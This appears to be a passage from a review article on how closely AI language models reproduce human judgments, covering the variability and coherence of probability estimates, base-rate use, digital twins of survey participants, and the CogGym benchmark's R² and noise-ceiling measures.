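Kamath and colleagues tried several ways of making the models' answers more varied, using the 30 inferences from the baseline. Raising the temperature helped somewhat, but before the ratings varied as much as people's, many replies became endless strings of random tokens. Giving the models a different persona for each run, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa who is saving up to travel, sometimes widened the spread slightly. Increasing the amount of reasoning from low to high did not significantly change any model's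 median rating on any of the inferences. Pooling the ratings of all the models worked best, presumably because ratings varied more between models than between runs of the same model. However, the pooled ratings still matched those of the original participants less closely than the new group of people's ratings did.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied even less, typically giving the same number all 30 times. At low and medium effort it never showed written reasoning, and the researchers left it out of their main results because they couldn't tell whether it had reasoned at all. Wu and colleagues found sharply peaked answers in models released as late as April 2026, so the narrow spread is not limited to the eight models in ProbCOPA.

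Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used the ProbCOPA situations to study hindsight in still newer models. People who learn that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. When Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome and asked them to predict it from the situation alone, they gave slightly lower probabilities than they had without knowing it, the opposite of the human error.

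### Do the probabilities fit together?

Even without human data, a researcher can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about events such as a rainy or cold day in England. For any two events A and B,

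P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

People's answers usually give a total above zero. One explanation is that people pull every judgment towards the middle of the scale. In the version that Zhu and Griffiths favour, someone with an underlying belief θ draws N mental samples and combines them with a prior of strength β, so that the average judgment is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Beliefs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 satisfy the rule because 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, but they become judgments of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. In formulas with as many minus signs as plus signs, the added constants cancel out, and people's totals are close to zero.

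All four models showed this pattern, though the larger ones deviated less. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the answers also varied most for middling probabilities, as people's do. The pattern in the totals doesn't prove that models draw mental samples, since a respondent who always said 0.5 would produce a similar one.

Newer models are much more coherent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven of them follow the law of total probability. For example, suppose a model gives a news source a 70% chance of being careful, and gives a claim from that source a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. On average, the direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2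 percentage points of the values implied by their other answers.

Other models had larger gaps, and Potash reworded some questions to find out why. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so its judgments really did contradict each other and asking again would not fix them. These contradictions also don't look like a shared human bias, because they varied from item to item and any overall lean was upward in Claude Haiku 5.5 and downward in Gemini. In every model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, so a large gap can be a sign of an unreliable answer when no answer key exists.

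Newer models rarely make the Linda problem mistake of rating a combination of two things as more likely than one of them. Jhang cites a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made this mistake in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no such mistakes in English by Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Familiarity with the problem may explain some of this success. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev answered a Linda-type question correctly all 500 times but got an edited version wrong all 500 times.

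### Base rates

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 9 who are ill and 99 who are healthy will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or about 8%. People often neglect the base rate, here the 1%, and give a much higher figure. With a base rate of 10% the right answer is 50%, and with 30% it is 79%.

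Jhang varied the base rate in this way and measured how far each model's answers moved with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 means using it correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored close to 1, with small errors. They did not show the human bias on these problems, which stated the numbers clearly.

Smaller models did worse when Jhang put the numbers into a story. When models gave a single direct estimate, four that wrote no reasoning were off by 11 to 26 percentage points on average, while the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was off by less than 0.1. Graded answers to such problems may therefore depend on whether the model does the arithmetic.

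Jhang also tested whether a model is more accurate when it gives several estimates in one reply, since averaging a person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy. Four smaller models did worse this way. Their average error was 5.1 points with one estimate, 7.8 with several and 10.5 when each estimate also had a weight. Telling the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the average error to 0.8 points.

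People also seem to follow Bayes's rule more closely than AI models do when they have little information. In the number game, people see a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge which others fit. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found that after one example, people judged other numbers to fit to varying degrees, roughly as a Bayesian model would. An OpenAI GPT model rarely went beyond the example, and it needed four examples to come as close to the Bayesian model as people did.

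### One model is not a crowd

The spread in ProbCOPA's human ratings comes from 25 to 30 different people, while each model's spread comes from one model answering 30 times. A closer human equivalent would be one person who answers 30 times and forgets each answer before giving the next. Kamath and colleagues' participants rated each inference only once, so we don't know how much such a person's ratings would vary. They would vary at least a little, because experiments that repeat a question have found that people's probability judgments change even when they learn nothing new. Claude Opus 4.6, which gave 30 identical answers, was probably steadier than any person, but the other models may not have been.

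Whether consistent answers are a fault depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a model about the chance of a delay on the motorway would prefer to get the same answer twice. A researcher who uses the model to simulate 30 participants needs its answers to vary as much as 30 people's would, and will overestimate effect sizes if they don't. Personas should have added some of that variation, and their failure to do so is evidence against using models this way.

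The difference between one model and a crowd can't explain why these models mostly answered higher or lower where the human median was near 50, though. One person can answer 50 thirty times in a row, and so could a model.

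## Do AI models capture how people differ from one another?

A model can reproduce the spread of answers in a crowd without behaving like any individual in it. In the photograph known as The Dress, some people see a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one, and most are confident about what they see. Suppose that 60 people in 100 see blue and black. A model that answers "blue and black" on 60% of its runs and "white and gold" on the rest reproduces that split. But hardly anyone switches between answers like this, because a person who sees white and gold today will probably see it tomorrow too.

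A researcher might want a model to reproduce the split in the whole population, the differences between groups (if, say, older people saw white and gold more often), or the consistent pattern of one person's answers. A model can match the population without matching individuals. For example, 60 of 100 simulated participants might always answer "blue and black" and the other 40 "white and gold", exactly matching the split among the 100 real people. If the researcher pairs simulated and real participants at random, only about 52% of the pairs will agree (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than tossing a coin.

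### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the spread of answers in a population. Its 20 datasets include ChaosNLI and questions about opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, gambles and jokes. For each question, the model is given a description of the people who answered it and predicts what share of them chose each option.

The score uses the total variation distance d, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. It compares the model with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

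score = 100 × (1 − d(people, model) / d(people, uniform guess))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. Suppose people split 80 to 20 between two answers and a model always picks the majority answer. The model is fully accurate when graded against the majority answer. Its distance from people is 0.2 and a uniform guess's is 0.3, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.2/0.3) = 33. If people split 60 to 40, the same model is still fully accurate but scores −300.

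This formula divides by zero when people split evenly. For the published scores, Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average, across the whole dataset, of the distance between people's answers and a uniform guess. The majority answer to the 80-to-20 question still scores 33 if that average is 0.3, but it scores 0 if the average is 0.2 and 50 if it is 0.4.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten scored below zero. All 45 date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better. The leading models did best on opinion surveys but often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about conspiracy theories, manipulating other people and which jokes are funny. Developers train models not to endorse some of the views in these questions, which may make it harder for the models to predict how many people hold them.

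Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit was steadily smaller on questions where people were more divided, and tuning lowered the score on the most divided ones. For a question with two options, tuning went from helping to hurting at a split of about 76 to 24. A likely reason is that instruction tuning rewards a model for finding a single best answer. But the researchers read the untuned models' predictions from token probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the change in method may account for some of the difference.

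SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models that did well on a test with an answer key therefore also tended to do well at predicting how people disagree, which makes it harder to draw a sharp line between benchmarks and tests of likeness to people. Knowing a lot about the world probably includes knowing what people think. The correlation with a mathematics competition was only 0.48. However, Hu and colleagues had these figures for just eight models, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics.

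The correlation doesn't necessarily contradict Hagendorff and colleagues' finding that models became less like people as they became more accurate. In that study the models solved the problems themselves, while in SimBench they predict other people's answers.

### Differences between groups

In another part of SimBench, the model must predict the answers of a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49. All five models that Hu and colleagues tested scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on this than on predicting the general population's answers to the same questions. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2 points). The researchers picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on an ordinary survey would probably be smaller.

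Scoring a model on each group separately doesn't directly measure whether it gets the differences between groups right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports how often models predicted the direction of such differences in opinion surveys. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.9%, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic data. Predicting no difference counted as half right, so a model that ignored the groups would have scored 50%. Current models are therefore fairly good at predicting which way groups differ, though they could still exaggerate the differences.

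### A twin that gives everyone the average answer

Knowing a group's typical answer is not enough to know one person's. In this invented example, three people rate their enjoyment of three things from 0 to 10, and every digital twin gives the average rating.

| | Holidays | Housework | Going to the dentist | Correlation with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |
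| Cleo | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Every twin | 9 | 5 | 2 | |

The twins' ratings are off by only two-thirds of a point on average. They also follow each person's profile closely, because all three people prefer holidays to housework and housework to the dentist. But the twins don't show that Ana minds the dentist more than Cleo does. To test whether twins capture such differences, a researcher has to take one question at a time and check whether the people who gave higher ratings have twins that did so too. These twins all give the same rating on each question, so that correlation can't be calculated.

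Twins can also rank people correctly while getting their ratings wrong. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe two people with similar backgrounds in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based only on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on more data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

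### Twin-2K-500

The twins in Zhang and Ma's study of biases came from *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset collected by Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025). Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours answering questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, and taking part in experiments. A few weeks later they answered 88 of the questions again.

Toubia and colleagues gave each twin a person's other answers and asked it the 88 questions. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy was the share of the twin's answers that matched the person's. For ratings, they divided the gap between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from one. GPT-4.1-mini's twins were 71.72% accurate, while people were 81.72% accurate at reproducing their own earlier answers.

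By this measure the twins were 88% as accurate as the people themselves, but random guessing was 59.17% accurate. The twins closed about 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. Giving everyone the average answer would also close much of that gap, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much the twins captured about each person.

Zhang and Ma tested six other models at the individual level, and accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations between each person's profile across several questions and their twin's were medium to large. Across different people answering the same question, most correlations between people's answers and their twins' were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give. The twins also tended to answer too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. These results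 would be expected if the twins stay close to the average.

The questions in Twin-2K-500 include well-known experiments that models may have seen in training. Peng, Toubia and colleagues therefore invited the same people to 19 further studies with 164 outcomes, many of them new. They compared twins based on all of a person's earlier answers with twins based on less information.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
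|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The model given no information about the participants still had a small positive correlation because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographics did not significantly improve accuracy. It improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

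The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, just as models' ratings of single judgments vary less than people's. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model given no information about individuals than to those of the people the twins represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a researcher who relied on them would misjudge some groups more than others.

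The data may partly explain the twins' low correlation with people's answers. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary machine-learning program to predict each new answer from the same personal records. Even after it had learned from 650 other people's answers to the question, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. The program needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins, which can be used without any, an advantage when nobody has answered the question yet.

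### What the twins miss

A low correlation could also mean that people are inconsistent, since no model can predict an answer that a person would change next week. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to find out. They divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's reaction to this question + noise

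In the invented example, Cleo has a general tendency to give higher ratings than average. Ana reacts differently to particular questions, enjoying housework more than the others do but holidays less. The noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again.

Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answers and found that 6.4% of the remaining variation came from general tendencies, 54.8% from reactions to particular questions, and 38.8% from noise. The twins captured about a third of the variation in general tendencies but only a tenth of that in reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of the variation in these reactions, so people's inconsistency explains only a small part of the twins' failure.

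Ahn and colleagues also predicted each person's answers using the average of other people's answers, as in the invented example. This was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. In their reconstruction of the original Twin-2K-500 test, the average was 75.6% accurate and the twins were 72.7% accurate. This explains how Toubia and colleagues could report encouraging results while Peng and colleagues, using twins of the same people, reported disappointing ones. Toubia and colleagues measured how close the twins came to each answer, and a twin can score well on that measure by staying near the average. Peng and colleagues also measured whether the twins captured how people differ from one another.

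Comparing the twins with the average answer is a little unfair to the twins, because researchers can calculate that average only by asking real people the question. The twins' predictions also reflected some personal information. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the predictions explained only 4.44% of the variation, but this fell to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues assigned them to the wrong people.

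Twins can become more varied without becoming more like the individuals they represent. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But according to Ahn and colleagues, the share of variation it explained through people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Like the randomly paired viewers of The Dress, the twins disagreed with one another about as much as people do, but their disagreements mostly didn't match those of the people they represented.

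### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that richer personal data helps. In voice interviews lasting about two hours each, an AI program asked 1,052 American adults about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

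Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it different kinds of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They left those answers out of the prompt and excluded questions that nearly repeated an interview question. They measured accuracy as the share of predictions that exactly matched the person's own answers.

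| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin based on demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin based on other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin based on the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin based on both | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Twins based on demographics were barely better at predicting people's answers than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. These twins also captured more of what distinguished each person. In a check on 200 participants, twins based on demographics matched the person 61% of the time and a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. Twins based on the interview and survey matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation 64%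 of the time.

These twins clearly did more than give everyone the average answer, unlike those in the Twin-2K-500 studies. The newer model may have helped, but Peng and colleagues got no better results from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than from GPT-4.1. A more likely reason is that the personal data was more relevant to the questions, many of which were about politics, religion and family, topics the interview also covered. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in Twin-2K-500. On questions about support for policies, the twins' success at predicting people's reactions to particular questions accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people, compared with 0.4% on other questions.

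More text from a person does not always help a model capture how that person differs from others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from text they had written. In many of the tests, the predictions stayed close to the scores expected of people in general.

The interviews and surveys also didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by 0.27 with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money is at stake.

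The twins' opinions also followed political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among twins based on demographics, and 0.38 among twins based on the interview and survey. Liberals' twins were therefore more consistently liberal than the liberals themselves, which exaggerates the difference between political groups even if each group's twins lean in the correct direction.

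Several of the researchers founded or hold shares in companies that simulate people with AI, though they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

### Does a twin's personality score mean the same thing?

Researchers often add up the answers to several questions to get one score, as they do for each of the Big Five personality traits. The openness score, for example, might combine an interest in art with an interest in abstract ideas. If these interests went together only loosely in people but almost always in their digital twins, a researcher could infer less from a high score about a person than about that person's twin. Scores are comparable only if the questions are related in the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance.

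Zhang and Ma tested this with twins based on different amounts of personal information. They first checked whether the questions formed the same clusters in people and twins (configural invariance). Then they checked whether each question was tied to the rest of its cluster as strongly in twins as in people (metric invariance).

On a 44-question Big Five test from Twin-2K-500, the questions formed the expected five clusters when answered by twins based on Gemma-4-31B-it, no matter how much information the twins had. With the other three models, the questions formed these clusters only some of the time. None of the four models passed the second check, and more than half of the questions differed in how strongly they were tied to their clusters.

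A 60-question test with 702 other people gave somewhat better results on the second check, with differences on fewer than half of the questions. But Zhang and Ma first had to remove questions that fell into the wrong clusters, and even the human answers did not form five clean clusters. In both tests, twins given only the information most closely related to the traits did nearly as well as twins given all of it.

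A twin can therefore have the same openness score as the person it represents, but for different reasons. If a researcher used twins to study whether openness is related to political views, for example, the result could partly reflect how the model links answers, even if every twin's score were correct.

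## How close do models come to people across many experiments?

Zhang and Ma used 16 tests of bias and HumanStudy-Bench uses 12 studies. How human-like the models seemed depended heavily on the choice of tasks. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues presented CogGym, a much larger set of 258 experiments from 100 published papers, and tested 50 models on it. The experiments are about common-sense reasoning, such as judging what caused an event, what somebody knows, whether an act is permissible or what a speaker means. Of these experiments, 91 use only text, 82 use images and 85 use video.

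Cognitive scientists write their experiments in different programs, so a researcher would normally have to rebuild each one before giving it to a model. CogGym describes every experiment in a single format, the Experiment Markup Language, which lists the instructions, trials and possible responses. Software turns this description into a web page for people and a prompt for models. In one example, a ball hits a switch and a machine turns on. People and models rate how much the ball caused this, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("completely"), using a slider for people and a typed number for models. AI agents compared the converted experiments with the original papers. The researchers then audited the conversions and asked the original authors to do the same.

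### R² as a measure of fit

For a slider question, CogGym compares people's average answer with the model's. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the share of people who chose each option with the share of the model's runs that did. Model-human fit is the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers:

R² = [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)]² / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the model's average for item i, yᵢ is people's average, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all items. Suppose people rate four events at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates them at 20, 60, 40 and 80. The correlation is 0.8 and R² is 0.64, so a straight-line prediction from the model's ratings would account for 64% of the variation in people's ratings.

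CogGym calculates R² separately for each type of answer in an experiment, averages these values, and then averages across experiments. Random answers score 0.07 on the text experiments rather than zero, because some correlation arises by chance when there are few items, and squaring makes negative correlations positive. Squaring also means that a model that exactly reversed people's ratings would get a perfect score.

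### Split-half reliability

People's average responses would change a little if different people took part, so even a perfect model would not be expected to reach an R² of 1. To estimate how much the averages would change, researchers split the participants into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. CogGym does this 100 times per experiment to calculate the split-half reliability.

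It is lower than the correlation to expect between two full-sized groups, because each half has fewer people and therefore noisier averages. Let T be the variance of the true averages across items and e the variance that noise adds to the full group's averages. Halving the group doubles the noise, so the correlation between halves is

r = T / (T + 2e)

while the correlation between two full groups would be T / (T + e). The Spearman–Brown formula converts the first into the second:

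corrected r = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.80, T must be 8e, and the corrected value is 8/9, or 0.89.

Wu and colleagues call their human reference conservative, and the calculation in their appendix shows that a perfect model would be expected to score above it. They square the corrected correlation, which in this example gives 0.79. That is the R² to expect if a second group of people took the model's place, with noise in their averages too. A model that predicted the true averages exactly would add no noise, so its expected R² would be T / (T + e), or 0.89. In CogGym the difference is small, because a reference of 0.93 implies a limit of about 0.96 for a perfect model.

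Brain researchers call such a limit a noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) describes the same split-half correction for predictions of brain activity. Without a ceiling, researchers can't tell whether a low score comes from a bad model or noisy data.

### The results

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² on all three kinds of experiment. The lower half of the table shows how far the best models' predicted response distributions were from people's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

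| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distance, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance, human reference | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distance, uniform guess | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The human R² figures come from only 172 of the experiments, because the others lacked individual answers or had fewer than ten per judgment. On nearly the same subset, the best model scores were 0.60 for text, 0.53 for images and 0.23 for video. The video score is hard to reconcile with Gemini's average of 0.43 on all 85 video experiments. If Gemini averaged 0.23 on the 62 in the subset, it would have to average about 0.97 on the other 23, which is above the human reference. The true gap on video may therefore be larger than the table shows.

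CogGym measures how far models' answers are from people's, using Wasserstein distance for sliders and a similar measure for multiple choice. When models stated what percentage of people would give each answer, the best ones covered 78% of the way from a uniform guess to the human reference on text, 58% on images and 18% on video. When the researchers instead sampled Gemini's own answers ten times, its median distance on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about as far from people as a uniform guess. Its answers varied 38% as much as people's, compared with 72% for GPT-5.2 and 10% for Claude Opus.

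Gemini matched people almost perfectly on some experiments and barely at all on others, sometimes within a single paper. It did worst on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to do well and badly on the same experiments as Gemini, so switching to another company's model would probably not help much. Because fit varies so much between experiments, an average over 258 of them is a poor guide to any one. Hoq and Weninger similarly concluded from their headline experiment that researchers must check a model against human data for each new hypothesis.

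### Size and release date

Larger models matched people more closely. Among models with downloadable weights, the correlation between R² and size (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.81 for text and video and about 0.75 for images. In Meta's Llama 3 family, R² on text rose from 0.10 with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 0.25 with 3 billion, 0.35 with 8 billion and 0.48 with 70 billion.

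Newer models also tended to be larger, so Wu and colleagues estimated the effects of size and release date together. Among models of equal size, those released a year later had an estimated R² only 0.010 higher on text and 0.043 higher on images, neither of which was statistically significant, and 0.026 higher on video, which was. Most of the progress in downloadable models therefore seems to come with size. The analysis leaves out the leading closed models, whose developers don't publish model sizes. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was no better than the older GPT-4o on text (0.51 versus 0.52) but much better on images (0.47 versus 0.30).

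Models' fit to human responses has risen substantially over the past two years. In the same period, models almost reached the maximum score on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming). R² and accuracy are on different scales, so we can't compare their yearly gains directly, but models are much further from the human reference in CogGym than from full marks on these benchmarks. The researchers suggest that training explains the difference. Developers can generate large numbers of practice problems in maths and programming and reward correct answers, because a program can check a proof or a piece of code, but there is no such check for how much blame somebody deserves.

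An earlier version of CogGym, which tested 35 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 320 experiments, gave less encouraging results. Wu and colleagues reported that most models scored between 0.23 and 0.33, compared with a human reference of 0.85, and that progress had largely stagnated. If the human figure was uncorrected, the Spearman–Brown formula alone would raise it to about 0.92. The selection of experiments and models also changed between versions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much models improved.

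### Are the models simply better than people?

Hagendorff and colleagues found that models became less human-like as they stopped making human mistakes. If that were happening in CogGym, a low R² would be a sign of ability. Only 11 of the 258 experiments came from papers that reported accuracy. In those 11, average accuracy was 0.79 for people and 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also matched people more closely in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's (r = 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.93).

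That correlation is partly automatic, because where most people are right, a model that makes mistakes will also differ from people. With 11 experiments, the comparison can't rule out a small advantage for Gemini, but it makes it unlikely that the model was far ahead of people on these tasks. The result doesn't contradict Hagendorff and colleagues, because they wrote problems that people tend to get wrong, while CogGym's designers looked for experiments in which people reason well.

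Most of the other experiments ask for judgments with no agreed correct answer, so it is unclear what being better than people would mean. The researchers also picked out some of the worst mismatches, and several look like ordinary mistakes by the models. In one, a cloth covers a bicycle, and 97% of 29 participants correctly matched it to the bicycle rather than a table. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten runs. In another, pirates walk past a nearby map without picking it up and go straight to where they dig. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, with an average rating of 82 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 36.

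In other cases the models' answer is defensible but too confident. After seeing that an unknown program had produced 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 participants (18%) thought it was likely to produce 41. Every model's answer was yes in every run, because 41 is odd, like the other three numbers. People seem to have considered other rules, such as numbers in the teens and thirties.

### Are the human data unreliable?

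A poor fit could also come from problems in the original studies or errors in converting them. To test for both, Wu and colleagues reran 15 randomly chosen experiments on CogGym with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages had a mean R² of 0.84 with the original averages, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. If the conversion had badly distorted the tasks, the new participants should also have differed from the original ones.

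On average, the new participants fitted the original data better than Gemini did, but the gap varied widely between experiments. Gemini fitted slightly better in 3 of the 15. Two video experiments account for more than 40% of the overall difference. Gemini scored 0.15 and 0.21 on them, while the new participants scored 0.82 and 0.92.

The new participants also scored below the split-half references of 0.92 to 0.95. Splitting one group in half shows how much results vary with who happens to take part, but both halves saw the same version of the task in the same study. The repeated experiments used a new interface and different people, and 11 of the 15 had only 30 participants. This makes 0.84 a more realistic estimate of what another small group would score. By this estimate, the best model is still behind people, but by less than in the main table.

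### Do the models recognise the studies?

Models might have read the original papers during training, which could make the scores exaggerate how similar models are to people. It can't explain why fit is low, since remembering people's answers should raise it. To test whether models recognized the experiments, the researchers showed them the materials of 175 text and image experiments, without titles or authors, and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 (16.57%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5.

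Fit was only slightly higher for papers whose titles the models recalled more closely, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.12. None was statistically significant, though a weak relationship remains possible. The test is indirect, because a model may have learned a study's results without being able to recall its title. Recognition could also affect some experiments much more than others. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that language models showed some classic effects only when the prompt named the experiment.

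### A high R² without the effect

The experiments in CogGym test the effects of manipulations, but its main score doesn't measure any of those effects. It pools the conditions of each experiment into one R² and then averages over experiments. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their summary statistics miss a much finer diagnosis that many of the original designs would allow, such as whether a model can infer what people want but not how burdensome an action is for them.

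An invented experiment shows how much the pooling can hide. People rate how much blame someone deserves for taking the last biscuit, breaking a borrowed mug, losing a borrowed laptop or crashing a borrowed car. The experiment varies whether the person apologises. The average ratings are 10, 30, 60 and 80 with an apology, and each is 10 points higher without one. Four models rate the same eight cases.

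| | Effect of not apologising | R² with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | +10 | |
| Model that ignores the apology | 0 | 0.97 |
| Model that reverses the effect | −10 | 0.87 |
| Model that halves every difference | +5 | 1.00 |
| Model that ignores what the person did | +10 | 0.03 |

The first model gives ratings of 15, 35, 65 and 85 whether or not there is an apology. It misses the effect of the apology but still has an R² of 0.97, because about 97% of the variation in people's ratings comes from the differences between a biscuit, a mug, a laptop and a car. The last model rates every act 45 with an apology and 55 without one, which reproduces the effect exactly, but its R² is almost zero.

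The model that halves every difference gets a perfect score because correlation ignores scale. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues contrast it with another measure, predictive R², which starts from the squared errors:

predictive R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

This lowers that model's score to 0.75. But the model that ignores the apology still gets 0.97, so only comparing the conditions reveals its failure.

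Vision research has the same problem. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological experiments for testing image-recognition models, criticises benchmarks that score models on how well they predict people's errors or similarity judgments across many pictures. Psychologists have published many experiments that manipulate one variable to test how vision works, but developers of vision models have mostly ignored them.

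Studies that do score effects suggest that the difference matters in practice. In the HumanStudy-Bench technical report, Liu and colleagues compared effect sizes in models and people. The correlation was never above 0.31, which is an R² of about 0.10. They estimate that a perfect repetition with new human participants would reach a correlation of 0.93. One version of Claude Haiku 4.5 produced effects of roughly the right size overall but couldn't reproduce which were large and which were small. A researcher needs that information to choose between manipulations. HumanStudy-Bench's 12 studies differ from CogGym's and many of the models are small, so the figures aren't directly comparable with an R² of 0.59.

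GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects in 70 American survey experiments than at predicting their sizes. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the human ones across 156 comparisons of conditions. But GPT-4's raw predictions had only 10% less squared error than predicting no effect every time. Rescaling them by a factor estimated from the other studies raised that reduction to 66%.

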